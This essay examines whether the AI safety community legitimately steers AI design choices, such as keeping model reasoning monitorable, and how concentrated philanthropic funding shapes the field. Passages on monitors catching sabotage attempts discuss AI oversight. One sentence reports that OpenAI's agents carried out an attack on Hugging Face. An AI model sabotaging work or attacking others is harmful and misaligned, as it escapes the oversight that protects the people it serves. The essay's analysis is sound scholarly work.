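*Technocracy* is rule by experts on the ground of their expertise. Critics accuse the safety community of a private version of it, in which a few hundred specialists decide what kinds of AI are too dangerous to build and everyone else has to live with the result. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. The choice of an AI paradigm has large and lasting effects on everyone.
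2. The choice rests on value judgements as well as technical ones.
3. Such choices belong to people whom those affected have authorised or can hold to account.
4. Those affected have not authorised the safety community and cannot hold it to account.

Critics conclude that the community's paradigm steering is illegitimate.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is a main source for this argument, and it comes from close to the community. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study *existential risk*, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. They object that their field rests on an unusual set of moral beliefs, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the hope that humans will give rise to something better than humans, the view that we should maximise total well-being in the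 universe, and the view that effects on the very distant future should often decide what we do now.

Few people hold all three beliefs. Even among philosophers, only 23.6 per cent accept consequentialism, the family of moral theories to which the second belief belongs, according to a survey cited by Cremer and Kemp. They grant that an unpopular view may be true, but object that a small and powerful group relies on one such view while claiming to protect the whole species.

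*Democratising Risk* covers a field wider than AI and predates ChatGPT by a year, so it doesn't discuss chains of thought. But it does discuss *differential technological development*, the idea that paradigm steering comes from, which means speeding up some technologies and slowing others so that they arrive in the safest order. In the book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) ask how anyone can tell, years ahead, which of several technologies that don't exist yet will be the dangerous one, and why such fine adjustment should be easier than an outright ban. They complain that the field recommends research on aligned AI when it could recommend delaying AI or putting it under democratic control, so their paper offers little support to companies that want to be left alone.

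### Large and lasting effects

Some technical choices last a very long time. Cremer and Kemp give an example from the early industrial revolution, when water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. They argue that factory owners adopted steam anyway because they could put the engines in cities, where desperate workers were plentiful. If that is right, the interests of a few owners helped commit an economy to coal. AI may be similarly committed to the transformer, since companies have built their chips, software and skills around it.

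Other choices are easier to reverse. If a company loops a model's layers a few times and finds that it can't monitor the result, it can return to the old design for its next model, though it would lose some performance. Going back would be much harder once every company had looped its models' layers and customers had come to expect what looped models can do. The premise is therefore much more plausible for an industry-wide choice than for one company's choice about one model.

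The premise also holds whoever is right about the danger. Even if opaque reasoning is harmless, giving it up has a downside, since some people may wait longer for a treatment that faster AI would have helped to find. The effects are large either way, and equally large whether a company adopts an opaque design or researchers persuade it not to.

### Value judgements in a technical trade

Suppose a company can choose between two designs (the numbers here are invented). With the older one, an automated monitor reads the model's chain of thought and catches 95 out of every 100 attempts at sabotage. The newer design completes 10 per cent more research tasks, but the monitor catches only 80 out of every 100 attempts, so it misses four times as many.

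Engineers can measure all of this, but nobody can tell from the measurements alone whether the extra research is worth 15 more missed attempts. That depends on what the research is for, how much harm a missed attempt could do, and who benefits and who is harmed. A patient waiting for a new drug has a lot to gain from the faster model, while someone who never uses the model shares the risk and may gain very little.

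The monitor's operators must make a similar judgement about how suspicious a piece of reasoning has to look before the monitor stops the model and calls a person. A lower bar catches more sabotage but interrupts more honest work, so they have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each real attempt caught.

Anyone deciding whether to ban a design also faces two kinds of error: banning a harmless design and permitting a dangerous one. Let *p* be the probability that the design is dangerous, *C* the loss from banning it if it is harmless, and *L* the loss from permitting it if it is dangerous. A ban has the lower expected loss when

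p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

If permitting a dangerous design would be 99 times as bad as banning a harmless one, a ban makes sense once the probability that the design is dangerous passes 1 per cent. If it would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. Two people who agree that the probability is 5 per cent can therefore disagree about the ban without any technical disagreement.

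The size of *L* depends on whose lives count. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still come to exist if humanity stays on Earth, more than a million times the present population. Someone who gives each of these possible people the same weight as a living person will have a far larger *L* than someone who counts only the living, and will want a ban at a far lower probability. An unusual moral view could therefore produce a policy that most people would reject on the same evidence.

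Defenders of steering can reply that they don't need the unusual view. Somebody who cares only about the next 30 years and her own children still has a good reason to want AI systems that people can oversee. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, and think the serious disagreement is about which futures are worth protecting. This reply is fair, and it greatly weakens the complaint about unusual morality. But people who all want to avoid a disaster can still disagree about how much to give up to make it less likely.

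Estimating *p* involves judgement too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they are really giving its probability if their argument contains no mistake. Suppose engineers calculate that a design has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The overall probability is then

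(0.999 × 0.000001) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

This is eleven times the engineers' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake. A calculation that a design is dangerous could be mistaken too. Experts have to judge how far to trust their own reasoning, and they don't always judge this well.

Physicists have already had a version of this dispute, over whether experiments in particle colliders could destroy the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the acceptable level of risk depended on the personal criteria of whichever scientists the laboratories chose to consult. He warned that those criteria might match neither public opinion nor the views of experts in risk analysis. A one in 50 million chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. Physicists may be able to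 supply the probability, but they aren't trained to judge whether an experiment is worth that many expected deaths.

Kent's objection applies equally to OpenAI's judgement that Astra is monitorable enough and to Greenblatt's fear that it is not. The second premise is the strongest of the four.

### What expertise entitles people to decide

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what a society should do, but argues that this doesn't give them the right to decide. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. He holds that power over other people needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and that reasonable people will dispute any list of experts. They may suspect, for example, that those experts share a bias nobody has noticed yet. Estlund defends democracy partly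 because he thinks it makes better decisions than chance would, without singling anyone out as wiser.

This describes the AI case well. Reasonable people disagree about whether the relevant experts are those who study how AI could go wrong, those who build it, or those who study what technology does to societies.

Jason Brennan agrees with Estlund that knowledge alone gives nobody a right to rule, but in *Against Democracy* (2016) he argues that incompetence can take such a right away. If jurors ignore the evidence when they convict a defendant, the defendant has a legitimate complaint, however many jurors there were. Brennan thinks citizens have a similar complaint against voters who make high-stakes decisions carelessly. He is therefore willing to try *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable. One form he considers would keep universal suffrage but let a council of well-informed citizens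 veto laws.

Most voters have probably never heard of recurrent depth, so if they voted on it tomorrow they would have a lot in common with Brennan's jurors. But his argument gives safety researchers no right to decide for them. Brennan wants public rules for judging competence, whereas the safety community selected itself. A researcher who understands transformers may know very little about the economic cost of slowing AI down. Brennan's argument can also disqualify incompetent executives.

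One could instead defend democracy on the ground that large groups get things right. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine this defence as applied to choosing an AI system's values. The defence usually relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right answer, a majority of three voters will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority of 101 will be right about 2 per cent of the time. The theorem supports democracy only when voters are right more than half the time and don't all make the same mistakes. Voters who have heard about an unfamiliar technology from the same few sources may meet neither condition. Steingrüber and Baum add that supporters of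 expert rule can use the theorem too, by letting only experts vote.

Cremer and Kemp cite a different result, that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a group of individually better but similar people. This is a good reason for a field to recruit people who think differently, but a weaker reason to let the public decide, because a company could hire a diverse staff and still answer to nobody.

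The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi opposed outside direction of research altogether. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compares scientists to people working on a huge jigsaw puzzle. They make the best progress if each watches the others and adds whatever piece has just become possible. An official who told each of them where to work would only slow them down, because nobody at the centre knows what the solvers know between them. Scientists maintain standards by judging the work of colleagues in neighbouring fields.

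This is a good defence of one researcher's freedom to study monitorability and another's to study recurrent depth. The defence is much weaker once a company puts a design into a product, because Polanyi's scientists publish their results so that others can find the mistakes, while OpenAI keeps Astra's depth secret. His argument also counts against an industry agreement to leave a design unexplored, since the participants would be forbidding each other to pursue some lines of research.

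Philip Kitcher gives the public a larger role. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he calls science "well-ordered" when its agenda matches what representatives of every point of view would choose after learning what research could offer and listening to one another's needs. He doesn't want people simply to vote on their existing preferences. People deliberating this way would learn how much sabotage a monitor misses under each design and what the faster model could do for patients, then decide how much missed sabotage to accept in exchange for those benefits.

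Research can meet Kitcher's ideal standard by matching what well-informed citizens would have chosen, even if nobody ever brought them together. That makes the standard easy to abuse, because Greenblatt and Altman could each say that such citizens would agree with him. Cremer and Kemp ask for real deliberation instead, with assemblies of ordinary citizens discussing and approving policies for reducing risk before governments adopt them. This would be a better check, though assemblies would struggle to keep up if they had to approve every change that companies make to an architecture.

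In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich argues against demands for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He says that broad participation takes a lot of time and money, that much of it duplicates the work of existing democratic institutions, and that it is a poor remedy for many of the injustices that lead people to ask for it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies that carry out public decisions. On this view, technical details such as how many times data may pass through a layer don't need a referendum. A legislature can decide how much oversight AI systems must allow, an agency with its own engineers can work out what that means for an architecture, and courts can hear complaints.

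The third premise survives Himmelreich's objection because it allows people to make decisions as long as those affected can hold them to account through institutions of this kind. But his solution works only where an agency has the power to act, so it is weakest in a country whose legislature has left the matter to companies.

Steingrüber and Baum show that the premise is still too broad. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces a customer only if she has no reasonable alternative, such as using another assistant or walking to a shop. Many decisions about AI therefore need no public authority as long as people have real alternatives. But alternatives don't protect people who never chose the product from accidents it causes. The premise holds for choices that impose a serious risk on outsiders or leave everyone with only one option.

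### Is the safety community unaccountable?

The fourth premise is broadly true, because most of the people whom the community's work could affect cannot remove or correct any of its members. Some members do answer to others, however. Staff of the AI Security Institute work for a government that voters can remove. Researchers at companies answer to their managers, as the dismissals at OpenAI showed, and non-profits answer to boards and donors.

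The conclusion doesn't yet follow, because most of the community's steering is persuasion, which needs no mandate. Cremer and Kemp, who expected this defence, reply that scholars of existential risk are deliberately gaining influence. They point to a report by the UN Secretary-General that took up the field's ideas and a British prime minister who cited one of its leading authors. These examples show that powerful people listen to the field, but not that anyone has stopped exercising their own judgement. The argument is much stronger against an agreement that would bind the whole industry, though defenders of steering have three replies there.

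**"Otherwise a few companies decide."** If researchers stay silent, executives will still choose a paradigm and voters will still have no say. The critic can answer that one unelected group doesn't become legitimate because another is unelected too. She can add that AI companies at least have something to lose. President Trump made this point in September 2026, when he said that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, according to Common Dreams.

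However, a company can lose no more than it is worth, while a serious accident could do far more harm than that to other people. Customers can stop buying a product they found to be bad, but not in response to a small risk of disaster they don't know about. The critic is right that this reply gives researchers no authority, but by the critic's own argument, Altman has no more right to decide for everyone than Greenblatt does.

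**"People may prevent grave risks without a mandate."** Defenders of steering think AI researchers are in a similar position to a man who sees his neighbour lighting a bonfire beside a dry wood. He may warn the neighbour without waiting for a council vote, and if the fire starts to spread, he may put it out without asking. But this right applies only when the danger is serious and close, nobody with authority can deal with it in time, and the response goes no further than it needs to.

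Critics can dispute every one of these conditions. Experts disagree about how serious the danger is. Governments have also shown that they can act quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. An accelerationist who believes that slowing AI will lead to more deaths could claim the same right to intervene to speed it up.

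The critic also has historical reasons for suspicion. Cremer and Kemp describe how governments use emergencies to escape democratic control, as when the United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. They cite a study of natural disasters which found more deaths where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. This correlation undermines the assumption that suspending normal procedures makes people safer, but it doesn't prove that emergency powers cause deaths, since badly run governments may both rely on them more and protect people less well.

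The bonfire example justifies a warning, a refusal to help and perhaps a temporary halt, but it doesn't entitle the man to write permanent rules about bonfires for the whole village. Some elected politicians accept that companies may have to coordinate before governments are ready. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), five legislators from New York, Illinois and California, called on the leading AI companies to negotiate limits on the pace of development that outsiders could verify. They said AI was probably moving faster than governments could, and that an agreement would not replace government action. Five state legislators can't authorise an industry-wide rule, but their request makes it harder to argue that companies would usurp the legislature by agreeing on a stopgap.

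**"We are asking governments to decide."** The best evidence for this reply is the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026 with the signatures of 1,134 employees of leading AI companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. They said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* emphasises that they were asking for the means to coordinate later and did not call for a slowdown now.

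A statement from October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. According to the text in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, one condition for lifting the ban is "strong public buy-in".

The critic can ask who decided what governments should hear. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI helped to word the July letter, so a company that might have to obey the new controls helped ask for them. A copy of the list of signatories by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the original 1,134, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. The public can't hold anonymous signatories to account, although employees who fear for their jobs have an understandable reason to hide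 their names. The letter also doesn't say who would design the tools and decide when to use them, and the signatories and their colleagues are obvious candidates.

A more direct problem with using this reply to defend steering in the Astra dispute is that the letter is about the speed of AI development, whereas Greenblatt's and Balesni's proposals were for a private agreement about architecture. Asking for public authority over speed doesn't give such an agreement public authority. The reply would be much stronger if the community also asked governments to approve the agreement and accepted a refusal.

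### Johnson's deference to the developers

Elected officials can also cite experts' superior knowledge as a reason not to regulate. In a CNN interview in September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that Congress was "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier", according to Common Dreams. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports that on CNN's *State of the Union* on 13 September he placed responsibility for the technology's safety on the industry. On 29 September he told CNBC that he hoped any restrictions would be voluntary (Stan 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*).

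Johnson is probably right that AI developers know more about AI than members of Congress do. But concluding that Congress therefore shouldn't make the rules commits Estlund's fallacy. Legislators can decide how safe a drug or an aircraft must be without being able to design one. They can hire experts who understand the details, and hear from others who disagree with those experts.

Johnson also trusted the developers to decide for themselves but was much less willing to act on their warnings. When he spoke on *State of the Union*, the heads of several leading companies were calling for a slowdown, and Amodei had just written that the industry should work with government to place permanent outside evaluators inside companies. Johnson said that the developers could slow down if they wanted to, but that Congress should resist imposing an "emergency moratorium".

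He also gave better reasons, arguing that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium and that regulation could smother innovation. In a March speech published by the Office of the Speaker (2026), he had similarly promised to "regulate only where we must" in the interest of American dominance. An elected leader is entitled to make such judgements about the national interest, and voters can remove him for them. If Congress studied AI architectures and then decided to leave them to companies, that decision would have some democratic authority, but Congress makes no such judgement when it leaves them to companies because it feels unqualified.

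Other members of the House have proposed ways to fill the gap in its knowledge. In a letter of 10 August (Casar's office, 2026), House members urged Johnson to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Common Dreams reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to create a federal agency that would receive reports from independent auditors in every leading AI company. Either measure would give Congress expert advice and still leave it to make the decision.

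### The argument that survives

Critics of the safety community can defend a narrower argument than their original one. Some choices between AI paradigms are hard to reverse and either expose outsiders to serious risk or close off a design for the whole industry. Making them means deciding how much capability to give up for more oversight, which technical knowledge can't settle. Nobody has the right to make such a choice for everyone unless the people affected have authorised them or can hold them to account through institutions such as legislatures, agencies and courts. Safety researchers don't meet this condition, so they would act illegitimately if they joined companies in imposing a lasting rule on the industry without public approval.

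Under this argument, Korbak and his co-authors are free to ask developers to consider monitorability, as they did in 2025. The argument would apply to the 2026 proposals if companies adopted them as a permanent agreement among themselves. It also applies to OpenAI if Astra's design exposes people outside the company to a serious risk that they had no chance to examine or refuse.

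## Philanthropic funding and a closely connected community

A researcher outside companies and government who wants to study the readability of an AI model's reasoning usually has to ask a donor for money, and there are few donors to choose from. One organisation supplies about 70 per cent of what the main AI safety funders give, and voters have no say in who runs it.

### Private money for public purposes

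In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that large foundations hold power that democracies should distrust. A company can lose customers over bad products and a politician can lose an election over bad decisions, but a foundation that makes bad grants has neither customers nor voters, and its grantees have good reason to keep their criticism to themselves. The state also subsidises foundations through tax deductions for donors. An American in a 35 per cent tax bracket who gives $100 to charity can save up to $35 in tax, so other taxpayers in effect cover about a third of a gift whose purpose the donor alone chose.

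Reich thinks foundations can partly justify this power by paying for long experiments. Companies need results fairly soon and politicians need them before an election, but a foundation can support an unfashionable idea for 20 years because nobody can punish it for waiting. If the idea works, citizens can decide through their government whether to adopt it. Reich's defence depends on foundations leaving that decision to them.

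In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that even a beneficial gift can put donors and other citizens in an unequal relationship. It can give the donor more influence than anyone else over a matter that concerns everybody. It can also be paternalistic. For example, a donor who funds a town's school on condition that it replaces music with extra mathematics overrules the parents, even though he may be right about what their children need.

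The charge of paternalism applies only loosely to AI safety. Paternalism means overruling people for their own good, whereas a donor who pays for research on monitoring AI systems mostly wants to stop those systems from harming others. The charge of unequal influence applies much better. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, can pay a hundred people to study the danger he worries about, while most citizens can at best write to their representative.

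### Who pays, and for what

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

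The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates how much each main funder gives, often from guesses based on public information. It leaves out the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, whose figure below comes from its own *Finances*. The shares are calculated from a 2025 total of roughly $575 million.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share of total | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 70% | $1B |
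| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 10% | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $30M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M |
| Future of Life Institute | $27M | 5% | no estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | none | $250M |

These shares are rough. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient covers a somewhat different set of grants from Coefficient's own figure, some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and some of the Future of Life Institute's grants may be unrelated to AI. The total also excludes what companies and governments spend on safety research. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, Coefficient's share will fall to about 56 per cent even as its giving more than doubles. But one of the new large funders is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

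Coefficient has recently preferred very large grants. It gave $160 million, its biggest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, drafted the 2026 proposal against more opaque designs. The grant supports Redwood's work as a whole, so it does not show that Coefficient endorses his proposal, but it makes him much better placed to argue for it.

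Smaller grants cover a wider range of subjects. According to the grants directory Granted AI, a 2025 call for proposals offered about $40 million across 21 research directions, including tests for models that fake good behaviour and methods of reading a model's internal activity. Many grantees work on several of these subjects, so it's hard to tell how much of the money supports readable reasoning.

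The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains how it chose grants worth $34.33 million. Twelve evaluators, three of them anonymous, each stated how much good more money would do at each applicant. Tallinn stated how far he would defer to each evaluator. Software combined the answers, and Tallinn could adjust the result. The evaluators included Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi and later covered the dismissals at OpenAI.

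SFF's technical grants included $276,000 for Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training, and $244,000 for a network working on the mathematical theory of agents. Some of its largest grants paid for argument and campaigning. SFF recommended about $2 million for Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, and $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence.

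The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. It says it accepts nothing from AI companies. Its largest donor, Vitalik Buterin, who helped create the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has no part in its decisions.

### The money from Anthropic

All these sums could soon look small. Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The listing price of $83 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its seven founders, who have promised to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, own about 1.69 billion shares between them, World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports. At the listing price, the promised gifts are worth

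1.69 billion × $83 × 0.8 ≈ $112 billion

If the founders gave 1 per cent of that to AI safety each year, they would give about as much as Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and that many of its 5,300 employees are suddenly rich.

Very little of this money has reached a charity yet. Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders' pledges voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not settled who will receive the gifts. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The share price fell below $83 within a week, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The founders would lose little control by giving their shares away. World Journal reports that a special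 class of stock gives them a combined 50.1 per cent of shareholder votes, and that each founder can still help direct those votes after giving away 98 per cent of their shares.

The likely recipients are easier to guess. Many people at Anthropic have ties to *effective altruism*, a movement that urges donors to work out where their money will do the most good. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in early 2026, more than twice the number from four of the company's main competitors combined. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in the company and, according to KSL, moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from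 it.

Critics expect donors whose fortunes are in AI shares to avoid funding groups that threaten the industry. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Elmore is not a neutral judge of why her group was turned down, but such donors would lose money if a campaign to pause AI succeeded.

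In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that only a handful of AI safety groups in Washington are ready to absorb large donations, and that most of them favour the same tactics. His example is a draft federal law from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which would have strengthened safety rules on the most advanced AI while overriding many state laws. Leading safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht fears other politicians will conclude that it is dangerous to propose any compromise the groups haven't already approved.

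He admits that he liked the draft, and the groups may have been right to hold out for a better one. But his point about concentration doesn't depend on whether that bill was good. If new donors can find only a few established groups, those groups grow, build better track records and attract the next donors, whether or not their tactics are the best available.

### Correlated judgement

Money is only one of the things that connect people in AI safety. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discloses that his wife works at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Coefficient has funded MATS since 2019, when it was a student side project. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some large companies and government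 institutes. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* lists Jake Mendel, one of the two Coefficient staff who recommended the Redwood grant, among its mentors. A trainee can therefore learn what good research looks like from someone who may later assess her grant application.

In a small, specialised field, the people qualified to judge a grant often know the applicant. These ties are not evidence of favouritism, and Berger chose to disclose his. The less obvious harm is that people who trained in the same place, read the same forums and apply to the same funder tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

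Suppose ten experts each estimate the probability that recurrent depth will make models impossible to monitor. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel out when we average the estimates. But suppose any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average is then only as accurate as the average of

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent estimates. Asking a hundred such experts barely helps, since it raises the figure only to about 2.

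In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues examine how this community forms its beliefs. They studied four of its activities qualitatively: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They found that people interested in effective altruism, the very long-term future and existential risk had merged into one community, whose recruiting and research supported each other. Forums and career advisers drew people in, while forecasts, papers and prizes produced the claims that made the work look urgent. Members then took these claims into companies, universities and government.

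The study is good evidence of how the parts are connected, but much weaker evidence that they produce bad research, because it did not compare AI safety with another young field or measure how often AI safety's claims turned out to be wrong. Cancer researchers also recruit students by telling them that cancer matters, and then publish work that confirms it. The study also predates reasoning models and the surge of money since 2024.

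Some direct testimony supports the claim that funding discourages dissent. After publishing *Democratising Risk* in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper because they feared it would offend the field's main funders, and that they had named Open Philanthropy. She did not identify the scholars, and other members of the community helped improve the paper. Her account doesn't show that Open Philanthropy ever punished a critic, but a funder that large can discourage criticism without meaning to if researchers merely suspect that it would punish them.

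Coefficient's efforts to move faster may make the problem worse. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Such speed could be very valuable if dangerous AI arrives within a few years, but it also gives people fewer chances to object. Berger himself warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors".

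### Public First Action's anonymous donors

Some AI safety money goes into elections. Public First Action is an American non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards and gives money to three *super PACs*, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on election advertising. Super PACs have to name their donors, but non-profits of Public First Action's type do not. A donor can therefore help pay for an election campaign through the non-profit without voters learning who she is.

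Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs in this way. Public First Action's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whom Public First Action declined to name. The public filings listed six people who gave directly to the super PACs, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic.

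The arrangement is legal and common in Washington, but it is hard to defend for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue and wants AI companies to disclose more. Anthropic's condition also achieves less than it seems to, because the group can use the $20 million for advertising about AI policy and spend more of its other money on elections. Voters were entitled to know who the anonymous donors were before they voted, even if every donor had good motives.

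### The claim of a coordinated network

Some critics believe these connections amount to a conspiracy. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of turning Americans against AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She had traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to a few donors, mainly Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud over his cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

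The sum is plausible. Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, and it now expects to commit $1 billion in a single year. Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion was a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Many differences between the two countries besides Moskovitz's grants could explain that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If donors paid for a campaign about "Godlike" AI, it does not seem to have persuaded most people. Bankman-Fried's money is also an unlikely explanation for public opinion, because FTX collapsed in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT.

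The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made a more detailed accusation in October 2026. It alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown and had exploited three events to win support for it: the attack on Hugging Face, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

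The funders' records support some of its links. It says that SFF funds Encode AI, one of two groups that helped organise the letter, and SFF's records show a $516,000 recommendation for Encode AI. Coefficient's records confirm that it funds Redwood, whose chief scientist helped to investigate the attack, and that Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the same investigation for METR, was on Coefficient's staff until 2025. SFF also recommended $548,000 for METR, which has since raised $71 million.

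Other links are wrong or weaker than they look. The Review says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but he is one of its five directors. It suggests that Anthropic's money could have passed through Public First Action to one of the super PACs, although Anthropic had barred that use of its gift. It reports that the letter had 1,300 signatures on 28 July, when it had 1,134. It also says that two congressmen accepted donations from Anthropic. American companies cannot give directly to candidates for Congress, so the money must have come from employees or a political committee.

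One of those congressmen is Obernolte, whom the Review presents as part of the same wave of activity. Yet he co-wrote the draft law that leading safety groups rejected, and one of those groups ran advertisements against his co-author. These conflicts make it unlikely that a secret command is directing all these people.

The accusation also makes too much of shared funders. Suppose seven out of ten safety organisations receive money from Coefficient, and none of them has ever spoken to another. If a reporter picks three at random, the chance that at least two share that funder is

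(3 × 0.7² × 0.3) + 0.7³ ≈ 0.78

A reporter would therefore probably expect to find shared funding even if nobody had coordinated anything. The same is true of friendships and shared former employers in a field with a few hundred core members.

The timing of Coxon's resignation is better evidence of planning. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X, and three accounts, including those of Kokotajlo and an Encode lawyer, reposted him within 15 minutes. He clearly arranged the publicity in advance, and he may have told sympathisers to expect it. Most people with something important to announce would do the same. To show that the whole sequence was a plot, the Review would need something like an earlier message or plan connecting the events. It offers none, and OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack that began the sequence.

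The connections also do not show that the community is wrong about AI. The Review grants that its recommendations might reduce existential risk. If Coefficient paid for a measurement of how readable Astra's reasoning is, another laboratory could repeat it, which would be a better check on the result than knowing which people had shared a house.

### What the funders' defenders say

Defenders often reply that industry spends far more. Anthropic's listing and the private share sales alongside it raised more than $107 billion, about a hundred times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Without donors, most of the people who understood these systems would work for the companies that sell them. That makes private funding for outside researchers valuable, but it does not make the donors accountable. The argument will also become less convincing as Anthropic's founders and employees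 begin to give, because much of the money for criticising AI companies will then come from people who got rich by building one.

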